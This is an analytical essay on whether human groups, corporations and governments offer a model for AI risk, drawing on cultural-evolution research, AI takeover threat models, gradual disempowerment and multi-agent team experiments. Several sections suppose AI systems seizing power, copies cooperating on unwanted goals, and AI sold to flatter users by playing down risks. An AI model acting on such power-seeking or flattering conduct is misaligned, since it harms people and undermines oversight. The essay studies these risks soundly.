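Alice is more intelligent than Bob, but Bob has the advantage of a better society. Comparing them shows that a good society can outweigh a difference in intelligence between two humans, but not that intelligence matters little. A chimpanzee raised in Bob's house would live in the same society but have almost none of his power, because it couldn't learn to read or hold a job. People can do more than their ancestors because they inherit more knowledge, but they must be intelligent enough to learn it.

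Grace's best guess, however, is that AI systems will easily surpass people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If a society's power comes from those two things, AI may be even better placed to compete with humans than the usual argument suggests.

Grace sees two obstacles. The first is that some knowledge isn't written down, because people pick it up from those around them or build it into objects. A factory's owner can profit from its design without being able to explain it. The second is that a person's power depends on what other people allow, such as holding a job, owning property or voting. An AI system that does brilliant work for no wages enriches its owner rather than itself. Even a paid AI would probably do better to sell its work than to build up a private stock of technology, just as a household does. Grace concludes that AI systems of around human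 ability would probably not destroy the world immediately or gain power as easily as people imagine. She doesn't claim this would hold for much more capable systems or for a large enough number of them.

### How a large group keeps its skills

This argument draws on research into cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that people build up over generations until no individual could recreate it. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come from networks of people who learn from each other, much as thoughts come from networks of neurons. They note that at least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Darwin and Wallace both discovered natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Charles Goodyear learned how to harden rubber when he accidentally touched some to a hot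 stove, but he already knew that the rubber industry needed a solution. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions to see how typical these stories are.

An earlier model by Henrich, an anthropologist, explains why the size of a group might matter. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them. Suppose the teacher has skill z, the average learner falls short by α, and β measures how much the learners differ from each other. With the curve Henrich used, which has a long upper tail, the best of N learners will on average have skill

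z − α + β ln N.

The skill improves over the generations if β ln N is greater than α, which means that the group needs more than e^(α/β) learners. If the average learner falls short by 10 points and β is 2, the results are:

| Learners | Change in the best person's skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 50 | −2.2 points |
| 148 | 0 |
| 500 | +2.4 points |
| 5,000 | +7.0 points |

Fifty people would gradually lose the skill, even though they are as intelligent as the people in the larger groups. If better teaching meant that the average learner fell short by 8 points instead of 10, 55 people would be enough to keep the skill. But size has diminishing returns, since each doubling of the number of learners adds only 1.4 points per generation. If harder skills are also harder to copy, progress stops once the losses from copying equal the gains.

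In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". His work with Henrich gives individual minds a larger role than this suggests. In their simulations, cumulative culture was more likely to take off among ancestors who were already good at learning by themselves, because they had knowledge worth copying. *Not by transmission alone* similarly argues that researchers have concentrated on how ideas spread and neglected how people invent them.

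### Does group size matter in practice?

Henrich used his model to explain why Tasmanian technology seemed to become simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. The islanders could no longer learn from people on the mainland. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) describes a later review of the archaeology, which argues there was no such decline. The Tasmanians lost some simple bone tools, but they made more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

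The mathematics is also in dispute. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports that Bentley and O'Brien suspect the result depends on the curve's long upper tail and on the assumption that learners strongly prefer the most skilled teachers. Muthukrishna and Henrich reply that a later analysis found the same effect with other curves, which answers the point about the tail but not the one about teachers. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) adds that the model works only if some people have implausibly high levels of skill.

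Evidence from real societies is mixed on whether larger populations develop more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But according to *Tool use as adaptation*, a study of North American hunter-gatherers by Collard and others favoured a different explanation, because people had more elaborate tools where their food supply was riskier. Even among farmers, better tools may be partly a cause of larger populations, since they can feed more people.

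Experiments can separate cause from effect, but their results have also conflicted. Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2021), in *Data from: Sociality influences cultural complexity*, report two experiments in which each participant learned from either one or five members of the previous "generation". In the first, beginners learned to use an image editor. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily among those with five teachers but not among those with one. The second began with trained experts in tying knots, and the skill declined faster over the generations when each learner had only one teacher.

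Fay and colleagues got the opposite result with paper planes. They tested 543 Australian students, most of whom built one plane each after studying planes by one, two or four members of the previous generation. Other students worked alone and built eight planes in a row. The change in flight distance between the first and eighth planes or generations was:

| Whose planes the students studied | Change in flight distance |
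|---|---|
| Only their own | +1.38 metres |
| One other person's | +1.21 metres |
| Two other people's | +0.22 metres |
| Four other people's | −0.23 metres |

The largest groups had the best planes to copy at the start, yet they made no progress. Students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, possibly because they couldn't remember them all. The students who worked alone had more practice, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others'.

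Learners with five teachers could choose the most successful one and ignore the rest, whereas Fay's students had to look at every plane. A much larger experiment suggests that this choice is crucial. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning*, 3,450 people in 20 populations passed methods for sorting numbers down through 12 generations. Complex methods survived when people could choose whom to learn from, but without that choice they often died out and simpler, less effective methods replaced them.

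More people therefore help when learners can recognise the best ideas. That ability also limited how much a company could gain by asking a thousand employees for suggestions. Most of this dispute doesn't affect Grace's argument, which requires only that people inherit knowledge they could never have worked out alone. The critics of Henrich's model don't deny this, but they question whether population size explains how much knowledge a society has.

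### Were past leaps in intelligence social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all belong to a Google research team, use this history to forecast how AI will develop. They call the common idea that a single machine will improve itself until it far surpasses humanity "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let people pass on knowledge so that each generation didn't have to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could.

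Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The example shows that a system can do something none of its members understands. But keeping track of grain is only one task, and the scribe could do many things the system could not, such as settle a quarrel or find his way home.

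The claim about brains fits the last few thousand years better than it does the whole of human evolution. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that human brains tripled in size over the last few million years. They think culture drove much of this growth, because larger brains could store more of what others knew. On their account, better brains and better social learning developed together.

Recent leaps in human power were social because brains evolve very slowly, and people who wanted to solve harder problems could only organise themselves better. AI developers can improve individual systems as well as how those systems work together, so human history gives little reason to think that progress in AI will come mainly from organisation.

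Evans and colleagues also found, in an earlier study, that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote out something like a debate between several points of view as they worked on a problem. Encouraging such debate changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that the debate contributes to their success. Models also reasoned this way more often when developers rewarded them only for accurate answers. The researchers conclude that good reasoning is a social process, even within one mind. But the finding suggests that one system can get some of the benefits of a group by arguing with itself, which makes a single powerful AI easier to imagine.

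The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that people cannot do alone. He described how Japanese factories after the Second World War gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it.

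Weyl's claim is close to DeWitt's, but he judges a system less by whether it can complete tasks in a human-like way than by whether it monitors itself and responds to new information. A religion could meet this standard by adapting for a thousand years, even if any competent engineer could solve more kinds of problem. Weyl's examples therefore don't show that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense already exists. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on whether groups count as superintelligent. He thinks AI systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

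### Collective stupidity

Petter Holme, who studies networks, admires Evans's work but finds the argument hollow. In the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he replies that groups produce stupidity as well as intelligence. He cites the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns of academic science. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, and collective stupidity now cancels any further gains. AI agents that learned from this knowledge might then get stuck at the same point.

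Holme doesn't claim to know this is true, and diminishing returns are weak evidence for it. Science may be slowing down because scientists have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. Mesoudi (2011) modelled this possibility in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. In the model, as knowledge accumulates, each generation spends longer learning it, until no time is left for discoveries. A society could reach this limit without anyone behaving stupidly. AI might escape this limit, because a developer can copy a trained system in far less time than it takes to educate a physicist.

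Groups are more prone than individuals to some mistakes, such as putting more money into a failing project. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Peer review, for example, gives scientists a reason to look for errors in each other's work. This partly answers Holme, but it also means that a billion connected AI agents would need suitable institutions to be wise.

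Holme's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people should stop basing arguments about AI on human society, though he admits that he has just done so himself. Today's AI agents resemble people because they learned from human writing, but developers may soon train them in ways that make them much less like people. Experiments are needed to find out how teams of AI agents perform.

### One AI system or a population?

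If human power comes largely from groups, we can't learn much about who would prevail by comparing one AI system with one person. Grace says the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. They probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

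A developer can run many copies of a system once it exists, so the second case doesn't require any single AI to be a genius. The imaginary AI that needed 30,000 years for the Manhattan Project would need one year if there were 30,000 copies of it and the work divided perfectly, though the copies would still need factories and uranium.

Then how fast the total amount of AI thinking grows matters a great deal. Grace describes a possible future in which AI does a tiny share of the world's thinking at first and most of it only after several decades, which gives people time to learn how to control it. Suppose AI systems now do a thousandth as much thinking as people do. They will catch up in ten years if the amount doubles every year, and in a little over three if it doubles every four months.

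But a million copies of one AI system are not equivalent to a million people. In Henrich's model, a group needs many learners because people copy each other badly. Copying an AI exactly loses nothing, so even one computer could preserve a skill indefinitely. But exact copying also produces no lucky mistakes, so it would never improve the skill by itself. According to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, a human population can also behave like a much smaller one when many learners copy one source. To gain as much as a human society does from its numbers, AI copies would have to develop different ideas, for example by working on different problems and sharing what they learned.

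The copies would be a threat as a group only if they also used their abilities for a common purpose. Grace distinguishes the total amount of AI thinking from the part that serves the systems' own goals, and from the still smaller part that goes into gaining power. A million AI systems working for rival companies might be no more united by a shared goal than a million human employees are. But copies with the same unwanted goal might cooperate more easily than strangers would.

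Evans and colleagues expect that hundreds of billions of AI agents or more will eventually work alongside people. They think developers rely too much on correcting each model through human feedback, as a parent corrects a child. They propose also designing institutions for AI agents, with fixed roles and systems that check each other. For example, a government's AI might inspect a company's hiring software for discrimination. They compare this to a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a juror should do, whoever fills those roles.

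A courtroom also depends on those people being different from each other. If the judge, both lawyers and all the jurors were copies of one AI model, they could share a blind spot, and giving them different roles wouldn't expose it. Institutions could make a varied population of AI systems safer, but each system would still have to be made trustworthy.

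## If corporations are powerful agents with goals unlike ours, why have they not destroyed us?

Companies can do far more than any person, and their goals differ from most people's. They have caused a great deal of harm, but humanity has survived them. Grace turns this into an objection to the usual case for AI catastrophe by putting "corporation" in place of "AI system" at each step:

| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
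|---|---|---|
| Goals | People will build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful | Investors will favour corporations that pursue goals, because these make money |
| Conflict | The goals will probably clash badly with human ones, which are hard to specify, and most goals give a reason to seek control | A goal such as maximising revenue leaves out most of what people want and gives the same reason to seek control |
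| Power | The systems will be more capable than people, so they will take control, either quickly or by gathering resources over time | Corporations are more capable than any one person, so they will take control in the same way |

Grace illustrates the second step with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects. Resources help with almost any goal, so an agent that pursues a goal without limit has a reason to take them from everyone else.

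If the case for AI catastrophe were complete, it would also apply to companies, which should have destroyed humanity by now or be well on the way. Grace grants that the argument points to real problems with companies, but people don't generally think those problems could end the human race. A defender might reply that companies consist of people, who can rein them in, or that companies are not clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace answers that the case for AI catastrophe then has to include these limits and show that they don't apply to AI.

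This demand is much weaker than the claim that AI is safe. Suppose a doctor argues that a new drug will kill patients because it raises their heart rate. Coffee does that too and hardly ever kills anyone, so the doctor's argument is missing something, such as how much the drug raises heart rate. But the example of coffee doesn't show that the drug is harmless. Grace thinks AI may well pose an existential risk, though she doesn't see how anyone could be almost certain of disaster.

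### Why companies don't try to take over the world

Corporations have not destroyed us partly because doing so would be a terrible way to achieve their goals. Grace says that control of the universe would help her find romance, but that the difficulty of getting it makes the idea laughable. In one future she describes, AI systems try to increase Amazon's market share while more or less obeying the law. People buy too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales.

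This protects people only while an attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, control of the world would be worth $10 trillion to it, and a failed attempt would destroy it. If an attempt has one chance in a million of succeeding, its expected value is only $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will not try. If the chance rises to 1%, the expected value is $100 billion, and the same company will make the attempt. Its goal is the same in both cases, so its good behaviour while it was weak is no evidence of how it would behave with more power.

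This assumes that the company takes every opportunity that serves its goal. Grace points out that many useful systems don't. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house but never look for strange new ways to do so. She thinks customers may prefer AI systems roughly like this, because employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

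This has a limit, because a developer can write down rules for tidying a house but nobody can do so for curing a disease that no doctor knows how to cure. A system that cured it must have found a new method, and new ways of reaching difficult goals often involve getting more money, computers or influence.

### What AI could have that companies lack

In Arbital, Yudkowsky gives several of the differences that Grace asks for by comparing companies with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips.

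An AI system could think faster than people, whereas a company reacts no faster than its employees. If the system thought a hundred times faster than its opponents, and they took a week to agree on a response, it would have the equivalent of almost two years to prepare. Today's language models already read and write much faster than people, but that speed doesn't help when they have to wait for a chemical reaction or a delivery.

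An AI could also copy itself. A company that wants more engineers has to find them, train them and persuade them to work towards its aims, whereas developers can already run as many copies of a model as their computers allow. Yudkowsky assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly, which is less certain. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, one reader imagined taking over the world with thousands of copies of his own mind. Another replied that the copies would soon diverge and be more like identical twins.

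Whether the copies would cooperate probably depends on what they want. A thousand copies of someone who wants to be rich would be rivals, but copies of a machine that wants the world to contain more paperclips would be allies, because none of them would mind which one made the paperclips. Even then, they may not all reach the same decision, since Hägele and colleagues found that a single model can answer the same question differently each time.

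Another difference is that a single mind can use its own thoughts directly, while employees have to put theirs into words before their colleagues can use them. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine could instead enlarge a single mind until it solved problems that no committee could. Developers have already made individual models much larger, and larger models tend to make fewer errors. But AI agents that work together still communicate mostly in written messages, so a team of them loses some of the advantage of a single mind.

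Finally, a company has to deal with competitors, governments, trading partners and the public, which are also made up of people and so think as fast as it does. Yudkowsky fears that an AI project with a two-month lead could turn that lead into an overwhelming advantage if its system improved itself quickly enough. The system would then not need to trade or keep promises, because it could take what it wanted. Several developers now have systems of similar ability, so no single system is in that position, but this protects people only if the rival systems don't join forces.

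Grace doubts that intelligence matters as much as this list implies. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems may lack all three. She gives the example of elephants, which are much cleverer than gnats but don't control them. This shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, though humans, unlike elephants, are intelligent enough to invent insecticide.

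### Could a company ever outgrow humanity?

Companies lack an AI's special advantages, and growth gives them no obvious way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. The largest private employer, Walmart, has about two million staff, or roughly one in every four thousand people alive. It could hire more, but a larger staff would be harder to coordinate, and its members would still have aims of their own.

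AI systems might have one, because developers keep making them more capable. The case for catastrophe then requires only that developers continue until some system is a match for society, even if the first system to surpass a human is not. This is a good reply to Grace's point that a slightly superhuman AI would be far weaker than a civilisation.

But society also changes as AI improves. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers. A modern force of that size would have defeated the Incas even more easily, but it couldn't conquer Peru today, because Peru has modern weapons too. People may similarly use AI systems to guard against other AI systems. Whether they succeed depends on how quickly AI improves compared with their defences, and on whether the AI systems they use for defence are themselves trustworthy.

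### Members who would refuse

The most important item on Yudkowsky's list may be that even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being killed. He can imagine a board of directors manoeuvring itself into a decision that would wipe out humanity anyway, but companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once.

Laws also deter these people individually. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the gain would go to its shareholders, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. The company might profit on balance, but hardly anyone in it would have a good reason to take part.

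A plan that needs many people is particularly easy to stop. Suppose it needs fifty employees, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or warning outsiders. The chance that nobody does so is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If fifty copies of one AI system carried out the same plan and all reacted the same way, the chance would be 90%. Real employees are less independent than this, because they share managers and fear losing their jobs, and real copies are less uniform. But replacing the employees with copies would still remove much of the protection that comes from people making separate moral decisions.

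Companies' need for human members protects people best when a plan would harm the members themselves. It did little to protect smokers, because the harm fell mainly on tobacco companies' customers and came decades later. Employees may also see too little of a plan to recognise it as harmful. The need for human members is therefore a much better explanation of why companies haven't tried to kill everyone than of how they behave in general.

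Developers train today's AI systems to refuse many harmful requests, which partly substitutes for a conscience. But an employee may also refuse to help poison a river because her own children drink from it. An AI system doesn't need clean water, so whether it refuses depends entirely on how well its training worked.

### Are governments a better comparison?

Governments may be a better comparison than companies, because the AI systems people fear most are the most powerful ones. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments also have a far worse record. They have started world wars, killed millions of their own citizens and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most large cities.

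Governments are also partly responsible for companies' good record. No government would let a retailer keep nuclear missiles, and some retailers might keep them if they could. If companies had been the most powerful organisations, they might have behaved more like states.

Survival so far also doesn't show that the risk was small. If there had been a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, humanity would still have had a 45% chance (0.99^80) of getting through eighty years without one. The absence of a nuclear war so far is therefore little comfort to anyone who finds a 1% annual risk alarming.

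Part of Grace's objection still holds for governments, since none has ruled the whole world or lasted forever, though some have tried to do both. But soldiers and officials have carried out massacres for their governments, so having human members does not stop a group from causing catastrophes whose victims are mostly other people.

### Do organisations already improve their own intelligence?

Many people who fear AI expect an intelligence explosion, in which a system makes itself more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to improve itself again, and so on. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations, if we count their computers as part of them, already do something like this. They hire analysts, buy computing power and pay for AI research, which helps them make better decisions and raise more money to spend on the same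 things.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who has written about the risks of AI, had earlier told the author that organisations don't count as superhuman intelligences because they lack a person's versatility. He used "superhuman intelligence" to mean being at least as good as people at nearly every skill, including composing music and influencing others. An oil company may be better than anyone at drilling wells, but it is unlikely to write the best novels. He added that a company's thinking happens in brains that have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

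The author replies that only the skills an entity needs for its goals should count, so writing bad novels doesn't make an oil company less intelligent. This standard is too generous, because a thermostat has every skill its goal requires and nobody would call it highly intelligent. The reply about skulls is better, since many companies already own warehouses full of computers.

Versatility may matter less to the danger than either of them suggests. An organisation could do enormous damage without being able to write a symphony, as long as it was good at things like strategy, persuasion and designing weapons. An intelligence explosion depends less on versatility than on whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

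Suppose an organisation's first improvement adds 10 points to its ability. If each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each adds 10% more than the last, ten improvements will add about 159 points, and the gains will keep growing. The organisation improves itself in both cases, but its ability explodes only in the second. Grace similarly argues that feedback loops in AI can run at very different speeds, so anyone who is confident of disaster needs evidence that this one will be fast.

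Companies probably resemble the first case. According to Yudkowsky, their intelligence consists almost entirely of their employees' intelligence, and they can't redesign their employees' brains. Attempts to improve how a company thinks often produce more bureaucracy. Companies also ignore some available improvements. Very few run internal prediction markets, for example on whether a product will be ready on time. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the forecasts too often embarrass overconfident managers.

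An AI might also face limits. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that many problems grow harder so quickly that extra computing power achieves little. If each additional item doubles the time needed, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Some problems do grow this way when the solution must be perfect, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. But a delivery company does very well with a nearly shortest route, which computers can find for much longer lists. Another reader observed that diminishing returns in science set in long ago, during the centuries when humanity achieved the most.

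AI developers already use their systems to help write and test the software behind new ones, so today's AI plays some part in its own improvement, under human direction. These companies are also improving themselves. As a company hands more of its thinking over to AI, its improvement depends less on what human brains can do, and Muehlhauser's objection applies to it less.

### What if organisations no longer need people?

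People restrain a company only as long as it has human members. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother wants to drive her child to football practice. The company seeks profit, but its profit serves all these human purposes.

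Then the company replaces the inventor with a program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent algorithm. Each replacement makes the company more profitable. An automated investment fund buys its shares, and the company begins to sell batteries for trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could build mines, roads and factories and grow faster than ever, without doing anyone any good.

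Alexander gives a simple example of how this could happen. One company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses those robots to produce steel. If each robot takes one tonne of steel to make and produces two tonnes before it wears out, the number of robots doubles every generation. The two companies can trade with each other indefinitely, even if no human wants steel.

He sees a good reason why this might not happen. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve human demand, directly or indirectly. People should also ultimately own everything, even if they own it through many layers of funds. A closed loop could then form only by accident or because somebody paid for it.

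But small distortions could build up over a long chain. If each company passed on 99% of what its customers wanted, only 37% would be left after a hundred steps. Alexander's real example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic but wouldn't obviously serve anyone's needs.

A company without people would also have no one to object. Alexander suggests that it might be willing to kill its own shareholders, because its goal would be to maximise the value of their shares rather than to keep them alive. Rules might not stop it, since a superintelligent company would be very good at finding loopholes. He doesn't expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence will probably transform the world before anyone can build an economy around it.

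### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from companies to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI replaces that work, people lose the influence it gave them, and their deliberate steering becomes weaker too.

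In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses supply what ordinary people want because ordinary people earn money. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would mostly disappear and businesses would have less reason to supply what workers want.

People might become richer and still lose out. Suppose human incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold. People's share of all income would fall from 100% to 2%. They could afford more of anything that machines made cheaply, but automated companies might outbid them for land and energy.

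States also depend on people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that treats its people badly enough risks a strike, a revolt or a refusal to obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded mainly by oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

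Their less familiar argument, about culture, is that ideologies that ruin the communities that believe in them have tended to disappear along with those communities. This has never prevented harmful ideas, but it has limited how harmful an idea could be and still survive. If AI systems could preserve and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could outlast all the people it destroyed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state may not fix a failing economy, because the remedy can shift the problem to the state itself. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens no longer depend on employers, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did.

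This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none sought power. Each company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors were doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't.

Competition may work more slowly than they assume. Texas power companies, supermarkets and football teams kept making expensive mistakes that their rivals could have exploited. Grace also thinks some employers will avoid AI systems because they can't be sure of those systems' goals. But a firm that can survive its own overcautious pricing might not survive a competitor that does the same work at a hundredth of the cost.

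### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The main objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if AI systems do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned half of all income, a 50% tax on their earnings would leave people with three quarters of the total. So the likely result is extreme inequality, not the disempowerment of everyone.

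The same essay examines how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies could lose control. These leaders are few, so they could coordinate fairly easily, and if their AI systems were honest, the systems would warn them of the danger. The author thinks extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as a future in which everyone loses power even though AI systems do what people intend.

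This objection is strong against the claim that all people would lose power, but much weaker against the mechanism. A person who owns no shares would gain little from a few thousand others still controlling the economy. The author accepts this and thinks that competition could concentrate power even if nobody tried to seize it. Owners may also have less control than the objection assumes. Most shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, and they would know less if AI systems made the decisions too quickly for anyone to follow.

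The author also sketches how everyone might lose power. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies compete for customers who like flattery and don't want to hear about long-term risks. The companies sell them systems that play those risks down. People who insist on honest AI start fewer companies, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks. AI systems spend more and more resources on things no human values, and most people come to think this is fine.

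Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that Kulveit and colleagues give no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. Chinese and American systems, for example, seem unlikely to cooperate much. Society rarely unites to exploit a single person, except for extreme criminals, even though one person has almost no bargaining power against everyone else. The post therefore predicts lasting checks and balances, with widespread human ownership of AI.

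The argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require collusion, however. Two companies can each dismiss all their staff without coordinating, and competition gives them more reason to do it. The example of the lone individual is more useful because it suggests that people can be safe without being powerful. Pensioners and people too ill to work keep their rights although the economy doesn't depend on their labour. But they have relatives who work, and they live under laws written for a population that mostly works. Nobody knows whether those protections would last if almost everyone were in their position.

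Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for showing society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide. People also act on their expectations, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. People who fear losing their jobs could organise against AI long before it was able to replace them.

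Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that pressure from companies, states and culture would make resistance difficult. Jedlička's point still makes their forecast less certain, because protests and new laws could change what happens. That doesn't necessarily make the future safer, since he expects that the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions.

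A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility, meaning roughly that an AI system lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would help a company's owners change course, but it would not help employees whom the AI had already replaced on the owners' instructions. The owners might also reject a correction that would put them at a disadvantage to their competitors.

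## Do teams of AI agents behave like human organisations?

Researchers can give the same task to a single AI agent and to an AI organisation, a team of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. If every member runs on the same model as the single agent, the team's results can't be due to cleverer members. Nobody can do a similar test on a human company, because they would have to run the same company twice, once with its whole staff and once with a single employee doing everything.

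### When does a team beat one agent?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members work separately and a program joins their answers. A centralised team has a coordinator that divides the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members discuss the task with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between members.

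The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The members of each team shared roughly the number of steps given to an agent working alone. Companies usually have an advantage over these teams, because they get more working hours when they hire more people.

The results depended heavily on the task. These are the average scores on the sets where teams did best and worst:

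| | Financial analysis | Planning in the game Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 57% |
| Independent team | 55% | 17% |
| Centralised team | 63% | 28% |
| Decentralised team | 61% | 33% |
| Hybrid team | 60% | 35% |

The financial tasks were easy to split. A question about a merger may require news reports and company filings, and different agents can search them at the same time. The Minecraft tasks were sequential. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. Amdahl's law predicts that dividing a sequential task gains nothing, but these teams did much worse than one agent because they used their limited steps to send messages.

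On the other four sets of tasks, the largest improvement any team made over a single agent was 9%, in web research. Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A human group similarly has less to gain when one member can already do most of the work. Teams could still be useful as models improve, because people will also give better models harder tasks. The 45% figure comes from six sets of tasks, tested with models released by 2025.

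Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The coordinator's advantage is still plausible, because it could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer.

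In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect in AI teams that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total. These results measure token use, so they don't show that eight agents build the best application. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests choosing team size much as a firm decides whether to hire, by asking whether the next agent would add more than it costs.

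Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a newer test with a much larger team, in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten flaws per million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

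But Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within the core, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to look, which Anthropic could have given the separate agents too. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would have found more than either did alone.

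### Do AI teams share work and information well?

Looking for flaws is easy to divide among agents because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, in which a change to one part could break another. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Opus 4.6, but few of these reached the shared version of the game, often because they conflicted. Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

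Making one agent the chief executive had little effect, and all the games were bad. A company whose departments never touch each other's work also avoids conflicts, but it loses much of the benefit of having them in one company.

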